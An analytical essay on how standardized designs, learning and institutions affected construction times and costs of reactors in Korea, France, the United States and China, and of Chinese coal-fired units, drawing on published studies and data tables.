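Foreign companies built Korea's first three reactors under turnkey contracts, in which one supplier delivers a finished plant, and Korean firms did little more than civil works. For the next six, the utility KEPCO bought the main components separately and managed construction with help from a foreign engineering firm. For Yonggwang 3 and 4, begun in the late 1980s, Korean companies took the main contracts and hired foreign companies as subcontractors, which still guaranteed the work. Ahn and Han explain in *Korean Experience in Self-Reliance for Nuclear Power Technology* that the government could make technology transfer a condition of the contract because few countries were buying reactors then.

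KEPCO managed the projects and ran the plants, KOPEC designed the plant as a whole, and a Korean government research institute designed the reactor system until KOPEC took over that work. Hanjung made the heavy components, and Hyundai did the construction. Engineers from the American firm Combustion Engineering designed the reactor system jointly with Korean engineers, who also repeated design work as an exercise. By the next pair, Ulchin 3 and 4, the foreign companies were mainly consultants.

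KEPCO and its partners began planning a standard design in 1983. They spent about two years on the concept and another two reviewing the successes and failures in building and running earlier plants. Between 1989 and 1991 they developed the Korean standard plant from Yonggwang 3 and 4, which were a smaller version of Combustion Engineering's System 80 reactor. Ulchin 3 and 4 were the first standard plants, and four more pairs followed. In 2005 the industry renamed the design OPR1000, apparently to help sell it in Asia.

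Each new project repeated the earlier design with a few improvements and updates for the latest safety rules. The trade publication NS Energy describes the changes as small and strictly controlled. Korea therefore changed its design in small batches between pairs of reactors, a looser rule than Intel's but stricter than ordinary construction practice.

### How much time the standard design saved

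NS Energy reports that construction time fell from 64 months at Yonggwang 3 to 55 at Ulchin 5. If Yonggwang 3 was the first reactor in the series, Ulchin 5 was the seventh, 2.8 doublings later. That 14% fall is a learning rate of about 5% per doubling.

That rate depends on which reactors count as experience. Korea had nine reactors before Yonggwang 3, and it built three heavy-water reactors alongside the standard ones. If all of them count, Yonggwang 3 was the tenth reactor and Ulchin 5 the nineteenth. That is less than one doubling, and the learning rate is about 15%. With the faster fall between NEA's two Korean pairs, the rate would be 29%.

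The 55 months was probably a target. When the article came out, Korea had 18 reactors in operation and two under construction, so Ulchin 5, the nineteenth, could not have been finished. The reactors that followed came close to 55 months. The dates in this table are from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea* (2026) and, for the last four reactors, also from its *South Korea* (2026). Start-up means the first sustained chain reaction.

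| Reactor | Design | First concrete | Commercial operation | Months | Months from start-up to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin Kori 1 | OPR1000 | June 2006 | February 2011 | 56 | 7 |
| Shin Kori 2 | OPR1000 | August 2007 | July 2012 | 59 | 7 |
| Shin Wolsong 1 | OPR1000 | December 2007 | July 2012 | 55 | 6 |
| Shin Wolsong 2 | OPR1000 | September 2008 | July 2015 | 82 | about 6 |
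| Saeul 1 | APR1400 | October 2008 | December 2016 | 98 | 12 |
| Saeul 2 | APR1400 | September 2009 | September 2019 | 120 | 5 |
| Shin Hanul 1 | APR1400 | July 2012 | December 2022 | 125 | 7 |
| Shin Hanul 2 | APR1400 | June 2013 | April 2024 | 130 | 4 |
| Saeul 3 | APR1400 | April 2017 | October 2026 or later | at least 114 | at least 6 |
| Saeul 4 | APR1400 | September 2018 | 2027 or later | at least 100 | |
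| Shin Hanul 3 | APR1400 | May 2025 | 2032 (planned) | 80–91 (planned) | |
| Shin Hanul 4 | APR1400 | May 2026 | 2033 (planned) | 80–91 (planned) | |

Shin Wolsong 1 was the eleventh reactor of the series. At a 5% learning rate from Yonggwang 3 onward, it would have taken 53 months to build, but it took 55. The two-month difference is too small to show whether construction times had levelled off or were still falling slowly.

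Construction times then lengthened sharply. The APR1400 has a capacity of 1,400 megawatts, compared with about 1,000 for the OPR1000. Korea's first four APR1400s took between 98 and 130 months to build, each longer than the one before. Fitting Wright's formula to the first and fourth gives a learning rate of about minus 15%.

### Forged certificates and a new design

In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged quality documents for reactor parts, including test results for safety-related cables. The two Shin Wolsong reactors give the best idea of the delay this caused. They have the same design and stand on the same site, and the builders poured their first concrete nine months apart. The first took 55 months and entered service before the cable problem was discovered. The second had to wait for new cables and did not receive its operating licence until November 2014. It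 took 82 months, 27 more than the first.

Even the first reactor's 55 months makes its construction look somewhat better than it was, because the count stops at commercial operation. Its owner, KEPCO's nuclear subsidiary KHNP, later had to shut the reactor down to replace its cables.

Saeul 1 had the same cable problem, and its design was new. KHNP planned to build it in 51 months, faster than any OPR1000 in the table. Replacing the cables took more than 12 months and ended in November 2014. Faulty valve parts then delayed startup until December 2015. Without these two delays, which total about 25 months, the reactor would have taken about 73 months to build, still about 17 more than an OPR1000.

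Those 17 months are a rough estimate of the extra time it took to build a bigger, unfamiliar reactor, and they may include delays from other causes. Five of them came after start-up. The first APR1400 took 12 months to go from start-up to commercial operation, compared with about six or seven for the OPR1000s. The next three took five, seven and four months. Commissioning after start-up therefore got faster with repetition, as it had at Laguna Verde, although the projects as a whole got slower.

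The later reactors were not exact repeats either. Shin Hanul 1 and 2 were the first to use Korean-made coolant pumps and a Korean digital control system. Saeul 3 has the same basic design as Saeul 1 and 2, but KHNP strengthened it during construction to meet newer safety requirements (Patel 2026, *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*).

### Waiting for a licence

KHNP finished building Saeul 2 in late 2017, but the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, Korea's regulator, did not approve its operation until February 2019. Shin Hanul 1 and 2, which were 98% complete at the end of 2018, were delayed longer. KHNP had scheduled fuel loading at the first for June 2019, but the regulator wanted more safety checks and some modifications, so loading did not begin until July 2021. A month earlier, the prime minister had said he would ask the head of the commission to approve the plant.

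Construction was also slower, so licensing does not explain the whole delay. Shin Hanul 1 took about 77 months from first concrete to reach 98% completion, nearly two years longer than most of the last OPR1000s took to be finished.

KHNP applied for an operating licence for Saeul 3 in August 2020 and received it 64 months later, as long as Yonggwang 3 took from first concrete to commercial operation. The regulator's technical institute started its review in March 2022 and took three years and nine months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Commission Requests Additional Data... To Be Resubmitted on December 30*. The commission postponed its decision once because KHNP's accident management plan lacked information, then approved the licence by five votes to one at the end of December 2025, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Some of the 64 months overlapped with construction, so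 the licensing period cannot simply be subtracted from the total.

The reactor started up in April 2026. An automatic shutdown in August, which the regulator blamed on operator error, and a steam leak in September interrupted the tests. At the start of October, the World Nuclear Association still listed the reactor as under construction. Saeul 4 was waiting for its licence, with a decision due in December 2026.

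### Changes of government

Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 and promised to phase out nuclear power. KHNP stopped work on Saeul 3 and 4 that July while a government-appointed committee considered whether to finish them. The committee voted 59.5% in favor of finishing them, and the halt lasted about three months. KHNP had expected Saeul 3 to enter service in March 2021, so the halt accounts for only a small part of the reactor's delay of more than five years.

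The halt also cost little compared with the whole delay. 정 (2026), in *원전 정책 급변에 산업계 ‘흔들’…공급망 인력 줄고 공사비 1.2조 불어*, puts compensation and interest for the halt at about 100 billion won, and the extra construction cost of finishing late at nearly 1.2 trillion. The late finish therefore added about 14% to the pair's original budget of 8.63 trillion won.

The policy change did more damage to reactors that Korea had not yet started building. KHNP once expected Shin Hanul 3 and 4 to enter service in December 2022 and December 2023. It suspended their design in May 2017, but a later government revived them, and they are now due in 2032 and 2033. That delay of about ten years does not appear in the construction durations, which are measured from first concrete.

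Suppliers lost orders and staff in the meantime. According to industry figures that 정 obtained, they employed 22,355 people in 2016, 18,725 in 2021 and 20,645 in 2024. Their investment more than halved between 2016 and 2021. By 2024 sales and investment had passed their 2016 levels, but the number of workers had not.

A column in Asia Business Daily, *How to Make Cheap Nuclear Power Expensive*, calls policy risk the biggest cause of construction delays in Korea. That may be true of Shin Hanul 3 and 4, but it cannot be true of Shin Wolsong 2 and Saeul 1, which both entered service before Moon took office.

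### The dispute over costs

Korea's reputation rests on cost at least as much as on speed. Most of the evidence comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Korea was the only one of the seven where costs fell continuously, and its most recent reactors cost about half as much per kilowatt as its first, begun in 1971. That is a learning rate of roughly 14% over about 26 reactors.

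Two of the study's authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the Korean trend to the early import of large, already developed reactors and to a single utility that owns, designs and builds them all. The last point is too simple, since separate companies designed and built the reactors, although for the same customer each time.

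Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticized the original paper for selecting data and for using overnight costs, which leave out interest. They also noted that the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, so the original paper's claim that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power relied heavily on its least verifiable numbers.

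Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the paper they were examining variously gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28. Korea had only 24 in 2014, so they suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for unfinished ones. They also wrote that recent Korean reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, were at the high end of what reactors begun in the 1970s had cost worldwide. On this view, Korea's costs fell from a high starting point to an ordinary level.

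Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that the critics had confused different things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between a project's estimate and its final cost. That distinction is valid, because a reactor can go far over budget and still cost less than the one before. The Breakthrough Institute also offers the data set for download, which answers the complaint that outsiders could not see it, though publishing a utility's figures is not the same as auditing them.

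The objection about interest matters more for Korea now than it did in 2016. In NEA's interest example, building in ten years instead of five would cancel the entire drop in overnight cost between the two Korean pairs. The 2016 paper also came out before any APR1400 in Korea had entered commercial operation, so it could not include the final cost of one.

### Design, workforce or institutions

The nine-month saving from Yonggwang 3 to Ulchin 5 best fits the idea of learning from a standard design. The design, the workforce and the institutions all matured together over those years. Korean engineers also learned the imported design on Yonggwang 3, so part of the saving probably came from not having to repeat that training.

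People from the programme tend to credit its organization. Ahn and Han, who worked at KOPEC, credit the long-term national plan, the technology-transfer contracts and standardization. In *Technological Catching-up of Nuclear Power Plant in Korea* (2016), Lee and Lee, of the government's nuclear research institute, credit national research and government management. These explanations are plausible, but every Korean reactor of the period had these advantages, so the record cannot show how much each one helped.

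The slowdown is more informative because only some conditions changed. In the early 2010s Hyundai was building ten reactors at once, including the four at Barakah, so its workforce should have been as practised as ever, yet construction took longer. Ten projects at once may have stretched its managers too thin, but the long waits for cables and licences had little to do with the crews. Shin Wolsong 2 took 82 months despite its thoroughly proven design. Experienced builders and a familiar design could not keep a project on schedule once inspectors stopped trusting suppliers' documents and the regulator took longer over licences.

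Institutions therefore probably account for most of the change since 2012, and lenient inspection may account for some of the earlier speed. Shin Wolsong 1 opened quickly with cables that KHNP later had to replace, and stricter checks would have delayed it. If lenient inspection helped keep OPR1000 construction times at 55 to 59 months, a country that copied the design and hired the same builders could not count on building as fast.

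A single-country series can't settle this, because the usual firms built every OPR1000 in Korea for the same customer and under the same regulator. Barakah is the closest comparison, since much of the Korean team built the APR1400 there under a foreign regulator.

Shin Hanul 3 and 4 will give some evidence of how much a break between projects slows later construction. After pouring first concrete for Saeul 4, Korea did not do so for another reactor until Shin Hanul 3, 80 months later. At the rate of forgetting Thompson estimated for the Liberty shipyards, foundation crews would have lost more than nine-tenths of their experience in that time, though many of them presumably did similar work elsewhere. KHNP plans to take 80 to 91 months to build each reactor, which would be faster than any APR1400 yet finished in Korea but two to three years slower than the best OPR1000s.

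## Statistical studies of reactor fleets in China, France and the United States

Researchers have compared many reactors at once to separate influences that are hard to tell apart in the Korean record. They use regressions to estimate how cost or construction time varies with a reactor's size, date, design or builder when the other factors stay the same. This works well only if the factors vary independently, but utilities usually moved to bigger and newer designs as they gained experience, and safety rules tightened over the same years.

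### France's six series

France offers one of the best tests of standardization because its state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors in only six series. EDF started from a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse and made changes only when it placed a new bulk order. It was also its own architect-engineer, the firm that manages construction and coordinates the contractors.

For decades outsiders did not know what each French reactor had cost. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, estimated the costs from EDF's total yearly spending on reactors. He assumed a typical pattern of spending over a project and divided each year's total by the capacity that EDF built that year. On this estimate, the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation.

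In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published the cost of each pair of reactors. Using these figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) found in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* that the last pair had cost only about 1.5 times as much as the first. Grubler's estimates were close for the early reactors but far too high for the last ones. He had divided each year's spending by that year's capacity, which became unreliable when EDF was building very little.

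In the table below, the construction times are Grubler's, and the costs are averages of the audited figures for the pairs in each series.

| Series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Construction time (months) | Cost (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,219 |
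| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,443 |

Costs rose mainly when EDF changed series. The average cost went up by 22% from CP0 to CP1, by 14% from CP2 to P4 and by 18% from P'4 to N4. Within a series, costs varied a great deal but followed no steady trend. One CP1 pair at Gravelines cost €822 per kilowatt, and another at Tricastin, finished a year later, cost €1,247.

In each of EDF's last three series, the first pair finished was the most expensive. Later pairs cost on average 22% less in the P4 series and 12% less in the P'4 series, and the only other N4 pair cost 23% less. Further repetition brought no additional savings; the second P'4 pair cost €1,083 per kilowatt and the last €1,305. EDF therefore seems to have paid a first-of-a-kind premium each time it changed the larger designs and gained little from practice afterwards. The 900-megawatt series show no such premium, perhaps because EDF was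 copying a working American plant.

Building again on the same site did not reliably lower costs either. At nine sites, EDF followed one pair of reactors with another of the same series. The second pair was cheaper at five sites and more expensive at four, with an average saving of about 6%.

Construction in France did not get faster. The three 900-megawatt series took 63, 65 and 67 months on average, and later series took much longer. Some of the delay was deliberate, as at Barakah. EDF had ordered more reactors than France needed, and Grubler writes that after 1981 it stretched its schedules to keep its engineers and suppliers employed.

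Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also looked for savings from repetition that the general rise in costs could have hidden. They related the cost of the 29 pairs to reactor size, construction time, safety record and three counts of the reactors that EDF had already finished, covering all French reactors, those in the same size class and those in the same series. Size and total experience rose almost together, and ordinary regressions showed no significant effect of repetition. The two researchers then used principal component regression, which merges variables that move together into a few composite ones.

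With this method, each earlier reactor in the same series lowered the cost by about 0.6%, and each earlier one in the same size class lowered it by 0.5%. Each earlier French reactor of any kind raised it by 1.2%. Each new reactor in a series adds to all three counts, so its effects on the cost of the next one almost cancel out, which fits the flat costs within each series. The regression is weak evidence for the size of each separate effect, because the method estimates all the coefficients from just two composite variables.

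### Whose experience counts

Unlike EDF, American utilities ordered from several reactor makers, hired different architect-engineers and rarely built more than two of the same plant. Costs rose from about €600 per kilowatt for a reactor finished in 1972 to about €8,500 for one finished in 1989. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) combined the French and American figures, giving 128 observations and a much wider range of builders and designs.

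They divided each project's experience into four kinds, according to whether earlier reactors had the same architect-engineer, the same model, both or neither. Only experience with both in common lowered costs. Other firms' experience with the same model had no significant effect, as with the separately owned pizza stores. A standard design may therefore save much less when many firms build it separately than when one firm builds every reactor.

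Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel say that the second reactor of a model costs 12.4% less than the first when the same firm manages both. But 0.124 is the exponent in Wright's formula, which means that cost falls by about 8% each time the number of reactors built doubles. The tenth reactor would therefore cost about 25% less than the first.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that repetition did not shorten construction, but that building fewer different designs at the same time did. They measured variety with an index that equals 1 when every reactor under construction in a country is the same model. It averaged 0.47 in France and 0.15 in the United States. They estimate that a difference of that size shortens construction by about 17%. French reactors actually took about 30% less time to build than American ones. They suggest that less variety helps because inspectors can review a single design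 more quickly and suppliers have fewer different orders to fill.

Building faster also reduced the overnight cost. In the main model, a reactor that takes 10% longer to build costs about 20% more. Controlling for the number of nuclear patents lowers this to about 11%, so the size of the link is uncertain.

They then compared construction times for 291 reactors in six countries, and again found that countries with fewer designs under way built faster. The averages for individual countries fit this pattern less well. Britain had the most uniform programme, with an index of 0.86, but took an average of 8.6 years per reactor, while Japan averaged 4.1 years with an index of 0.34. A country that builds only one reactor at a time also scores 1 on this index, even if it never repeats a design.

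The two papers also reach opposite results on size, though Escobar Rangel worked on both. In the French data, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. In the combined French and American data, a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt, after allowing for its longer construction. EDF moved to larger reactors as it redesigned them, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of the new design in the French data.

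### Why American repeats cost more

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, using 50 years of US data, that plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design. This can be consistent with a learning rate of 8%, because the regression estimates the cost of a reactor relative to a similar one built at the same time without the prior experience, whereas Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the cost of later plants with that of earlier ones.

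Grubler estimates that American reactor costs rose 10% to 15% a year after inflation during the late 1970s and early 1980s. If costs rise by 10% a year, a utility's second reactor, built three years after its first, would cost 33% more without learning. With an 8% saving from experience, it would cost 22% more.

Eash-Gates and colleagues, as summarized in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributed 72% of the rise in US nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision and design reviews. They linked the increase to a continuous fall in labour productivity, caused partly by design changes that the regulator required during construction. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, safety rules could explain only some of the extra cost.

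Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a count of the American regulator's safety guidelines, which rose from 3 in 1970 to 143 by 1978. A utility that ordered the same plant twice in those years could not build both the same way. These plants are therefore a poor test of exact copying, but they can reasonably be used to study what happens to a standard design when the rules keep changing.

### How quickly each model reaches the grid

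Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization*, studied construction times for a much larger sample of 709 reactors whose construction began between 1951 and 2013. They used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates each reactor's chance of being connected to the grid in a given month if it has not been connected already. The sample can include unfinished reactors, so it isn't limited to projects that went well.

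One study grouped the reactors by model and compared each group with early American boiling-water reactors. France's 900-megawatt reactors were about 1.9 times as likely as the American ones to reach the grid in any given month. China's CPR-1000, which Chinese engineers developed from the same French design, was about 3.8 times as likely, though this estimate is less certain. Korea's models and France's 1,300-megawatt reactors did not differ significantly from the American group.

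These comparisons support standardization only indirectly. They show that some groups of reactors were built faster than others, but not whether later reactors in a group were built faster than earlier ones. All but two of the French 900-megawatt group were in France, and every CPR-1000 was in China, so the apparent effect of the reactor model may be due to the country. The estimates control for size, national income, economic growth and region, but not for each country separately. When Csereklyei and colleagues dropped the first reactor of each group in each country, their main conclusions did not change.

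They also found that reactors were built faster when the economy grew quickly or oil was expensive, conditions that favoured China's reactors of the 2000s. They concluded that standardization helps only if the buyer and supplier stay the same and the project is well managed.

*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) reports that construction times have risen in Western countries and stayed short in East Asia, and attributes part of the difference to how much power and capacity local governments have. Standardizing designs and building quickly may both be easier in a country with few local objections.

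### China's costs and its domestic suppliers

China has built more reactors in the past two decades than any other country and had 58 in operation in 2024. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that the overnight cost per watt of Chinese plants had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly level afterwards. From the 1960s to the 2000s, the cost per watt rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France.

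No independent auditor has checked the Chinese figures. In a talk at Harvard, the lead researcher, Shangwei Liu, explained how the group collected them. Liu's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* also gives results that the article leaves out. The group took total investment from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that owners must file. They then subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%, chosen because state-owned companies borrow at about 3% to 4%. Liu tried to use final costs, which matters because the Taishan plant cost about 70% more than its first budget.

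The foreign figures are also uncertain. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) originally used about $4 per watt for Flamanville 3 in France, the lowest of several published estimates. Its correction explains that French auditors later put the cost at more than $10 per watt. The contrast between China and France is therefore larger than the original chart showed.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the Chinese saving to domestic suppliers. In the 1990s, China imported whole reactors and made only the simpler parts, while Chinese firms did the civil works. Between 2005 and 2010, China built about 30 reactors of two Chinese models and began making the most complex components itself. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher domestic share had lower overnight costs. In a later article, *Can China Break Nuclear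 Power’s Cost Curse*, Liu (2025) adds that costs seem to stop falling in both China and Korea once the domestic share exceeds 75%.

The link between cost and domestic share is strong, but part of it may arise because companies calculate the share from contract values. If a foreign supplier raises its price, the plant costs more and the domestic share falls, even though Chinese firms make the same parts. The plants with the most foreign equipment were also often the first of their design in China, so their high costs could come from imported parts, a first-of-a-kind premium or both. Liu says the available data are not enough to tell whether the saving came from wages, larger production runs, cheap finance or subsidies.

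### Faster structures, slower equipment

Liu's group also tested whether firms built faster as they gained experience. They divided construction into structural work, which ends when a crane lowers the dome onto the reactor building, then equipment installation, then testing and commissioning. Chinese owners usually hire different firms for the structure and the installation, and test the plant themselves, so the researchers could follow each contractor's record.

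Firms with more experience finished structural work sooner but took longer to install equipment. Both results were statistically significant, though Liu did not say how large they were. He thinks structural work is much the same at every plant, while equipment differs between models and has become more complicated. The apartment builders in Israel showed a similar contrast.

The most experienced firms may have been slower because they were installing the newest and most complicated equipment, which seems more plausible than practice making installers slower. If so, the slowdown came mostly from changing designs, and firms that kept to one design might have improved.

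Most Chinese plants have at least two units of the same design, so first and second units can be compared. Liu found no significant difference in their construction times. He suggests that owners push hard to finish the first unit because they want its revenue and the publicity. Construction of the two units also overlaps heavily, which limits how much crews can apply what they learn on one to the other.

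This test could miss a small gain. China's 58 reactors make at most 29 pairs. If the gap between twins typically varies by about ten months around its average, an average gap of less than about four months would not be statistically significant. A typical reactor takes about 65 months to build, so second units could be up to 6% faster without the test detecting it. Korea's first standard reactors gained about that much with each doubling.

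The group's cost data cannot show whether second units were cheaper, because owners usually report one total for the whole plant and Liu assigned each twin unit the same cost per watt.

### Standard designs without much learning

The researchers' own accounts seem to disagree about why China's costs fell. In its summary, Deep Policy Lab credits standardized designs, domestic suppliers and industrial policy. In his talk, Liu said that builders had learned very little from experience. He found no significant learning rate for the CNP, one of the two main Chinese models. Costs fell for the CPR, but its builders were using more Chinese parts and putting more units on each site over the same period, so he could not say how much of the drop came from practice.

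The two accounts are compatible if the saving comes all at once with the second unit, as most of it did in the French cost model. If the first reactor of any design costs 140 and every later one costs 100, a country that builds 20 reactors to one design pays an average of 102 per reactor. With five designs of four reactors each, the average is 110, and with 20 different designs it is 140. Standardization saves a lot in this example, but a researcher who looked for falling costs after the second unit would find none.

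A standard design also helps domestic suppliers, because a firm can justify a new factory for pumps or steam generators if it expects many orders for the same part. Suppliers may also get better at making these parts. Liu's tests followed only the firms that build and install the plant, so lower prices from suppliers' learning would appear in his data as an effect of domestic content.

Liu's later article is more moderate than his talk. In it, he writes that savings came mostly from the first several units and did not continue, and he uses this to question engineering studies that forecast large, continuous reductions over 10 to 15 units. Bolisetti and colleagues made such a forecast, but theirs starts from a badly managed first plant. China's flat costs therefore do not refute it, though they are evidence against expecting the same fall in costs after a well-managed first plant.

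### The Hualong One

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China wanted safer reactors and began replacing the CPR and CNP designs. The main domestic replacement is the Hualong One, which two state companies developed jointly and build in slightly different versions. Rothwell (2024), in *Can the European nuclear power industry compete with the Chinese nuclear power industry?*, counted four in operation in China and twelve under construction in mid-2024.

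Rothwell reports an average of 5.4 years from first concrete to the first chain reaction for the CPR-1000, its improved version and the Hualong One combined. France's 900-megawatt reactors averaged the same. Only four of the 26 Chinese-designed units were Hualong Ones, so the average is weak evidence of how long the new design takes to build. If all four had taken two years longer than the rest, the average would have risen by less than four months. *The 15-Year Nuclear Construction Gap*, from the business blog Portfolio-PPlus, gives about 69 months for the first Hualong One, at Fuqing. If that is right, the new design initially added only a few months to Chinese construction times.

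Liu reports that the switch to advanced designs has raised costs, though many of those reactors were still under construction and their final costs may differ from the budgets. In his talk, he put the cost of current Chinese reactors at $1.80 to $2.50 per watt. According to Rothwell, China aims to build the Hualong One for less than $2.65 per watt after the first few units.

The early Hualong Ones therefore fit the French pattern, in which costs rise when the design changes. They can't show how much of the rise is permanent, because the new design and the stricter safety requirements arrived together. The twelve units under construction in 2024 are a better test. If they cost about as much as the older Chinese reactors, most of the increase was a first-of-a-kind premium. If they cost about as much as the first Hualong Ones, the extra money probably pays for safety equipment that each later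 unit will also need.

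## China's standardized coal units

China's coal plants are a much larger sample than its 58 reactors. By 2015 the country had 1,660 thermal generating units of 300 megawatts or more, most of them coal-fired, and it has added many since. A unit is one boiler with its turbine and generator, and a plant usually has two or more. If repetition keeps making heavy plants cheaper and quicker to build, the effect should be visible across these units, as should the point where the gains stop.

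A supercritical unit heats water above 374°C at such high pressure that it becomes a steam-like fluid without boiling, so the plant gets more electricity from each tonne of coal. An ultra-supercritical unit heats the steam above 600°C and is more efficient still. Its boiler needs special steel pipes, according to ERIA, an Asian economic research institute.

### A few sizes and three equipment makers

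Most new Chinese units come in a few sizes: about 300 megawatts, 600 or 660, and 1,000. Rawski (2017), in *Growth, Upgrading and Excess Cost in China's Electric Power Sector*, gives the number of thermal units in each class and their capacity in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts):

| Size of unit (megawatts) | Units in 2000 | Units in 2015 | Capacity in 2000 (GW) | Capacity in 2015 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
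| 600 and above | 22 | 609 | 13 | 416 |
| 300–599 | 291 | 1,051 | 97 | 346 |
| 100–299 | 608 | 721 | 91 | 119 |
| Under 100 | 4,314 | 5,145 | 82 | 89 |

Units of 300 megawatts or more account for about 95% of the growth in China's coal-fired capacity. State design institutes base the plants on reference designs, and three domestic firms, Dongfang, Harbin and Shanghai Electric, make most of the boilers and turbines. These firms learned the newer technology from European, American and Japanese companies. Officials used the size of the Chinese market to steer those companies into joint ventures and licensing agreements, much as Korea did with its reactors.

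China's coal units come in a few standard sizes, but several foreign firms supplied the technology, so two 1,000-megawatt units from different makers may not be close copies. The preferred size also kept rising. Rawski writes that China expanded by building larger plants rather than by replicating existing ones. Units in the top size class averaged 600 megawatts in 2000, while the 80 that China added to that class between 2013 and 2015 averaged about 840.

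The Chinese government's 2014 plan for upgrading coal power, *煤电节能减排升级与改造行动计划*, called in principle for new projects to use ultra-supercritical units of at least 600 megawatts. It also limited how much coal they could burn per kilowatt-hour. Designs have continued to change within a single unit size. Sxcoal's *China Energy Engineering starts construction on 2 GW Chongqing coal power plant* describes two new 1,000-megawatt units that should burn about 268 grams of coal per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 285 for existing units of that size.

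Builders of China's coal plants repeated a design for a few years and then moved to a bigger or hotter one, so the programme resembles EDF's six series of reactors more than Intel's identical factories.

### What happened to the cost

According to Rawski, the cost per kilowatt of new thermal plants fell by 38.4% between 1996 and 2004, while a national index of investment costs rose by 12%. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by about 45%. The cost then stayed roughly level until 2012 and declined slowly afterwards. Climate Policy Initiative's *Slowing the Growth of Coal Power in China* (2015) uses an estimate of about 4,000 yuan per kilowatt for 2012, or about $630 at that year's exchange rate.

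Rawski's figures imply that investment costs in general rose by about 24% between 2004 and 2012. Thermal plant costs stayed level, so a plant became about 19% cheaper relative to other construction projects.

Rawski attributes the long decline in costs to experience in making equipment and building plants, and compares it to the Liberty ships. The timing fits this explanation badly, because the steepest fall came before the building boom began in 2005. At a learning rate of 15%, a 45% fall takes 3.7 doublings of experience, so China would have needed to multiply its experience thirteenfold in eight years. Its thermal capacity took thirteen years to triple after 2000. Most of the early fall probably came from replacing imported equipment with Chinese equipment, as it did with reactors, though Rawski's figures do not separate this effect from learning.

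The boom years are a better test of repetition. China's total generating capacity grew about 2.6-fold between the end of 2004 and the end of 2012. If practice alone had caused the 19% fall, the learning rate would be about 15% per doubling, but several other things changed over the same years:

| Influence | What changed | Effect on cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and input prices | General investment costs rose by about 24% from 2004 to 2012 | Up |
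| Unit size | Units of 600 megawatts or more went from 5% of thermal capacity in 2000 to 43% in 2015 | Down |
| Steam conditions | Builders moved to supercritical and then ultra-supercritical units | Up |
| Pollution control | New plants increasingly included equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from their exhaust gas | Up |
| Domestic equipment | Chinese makers replaced foreign ones | Down |
| Practice | Builders and suppliers repeated similar units | Down |

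The index roughly corrects for the first influence, but the effect of size is harder to remove. If a 600-megawatt unit costs 1.7 times as much as a 300-megawatt one, it is 15% cheaper per kilowatt. Larger units accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in capacity after 2000, so the shift in size would have lowered the average cost by about 9%. The rest of the fall corresponds to a learning rate of about 8%, part of which is due to domestic equipment. Better steam conditions have the opposite effect, because a plant built in 2012 was better than one that cost the same in 2004. An 8% rate is plausible, but it depends heavily on the assumption about size. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7, the rate drops to about 4%.

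Experience also had a modest effect in an older American study. The economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose (1985) compared the construction costs of about 400 coal units that began operating between 1960 and 1980. Units cost less when the utility or its engineering firm had already built more of them. But costs per kilowatt rose sharply in the 1970s, by more than new pollution controls could explain. Rawski notes that thermal plants in North America and Western Europe have also become more expensive to build, while China's became cheaper.

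All the Chinese figures record what the owner paid, so they miss any savings that suppliers kept as profit. A boiler maker with a full order book has little reason to pass on what it saves through practice, and when orders fall it may cut its price without having learned anything. Rawski describes strong competition for contracts among state-controlled firms, which should have led them to pass on some of their savings. But the slow fall in costs after 2012 came as growth in electricity demand weakened, and lower supplier profits may explain as much of it as better methods do.

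### Cheap plants that stand idle

Building so many units at once also had a cost that is not included in figures per kilowatt. China's thermal plants ran for an average of 5,865 hours in 2005 and 4,165 in 2016. Running for fewer hours spreads a plant's construction cost over less electricity. This drop alone raised the construction cost per kilowatt-hour by about 41%, which more than offset the 19% that builders had saved.

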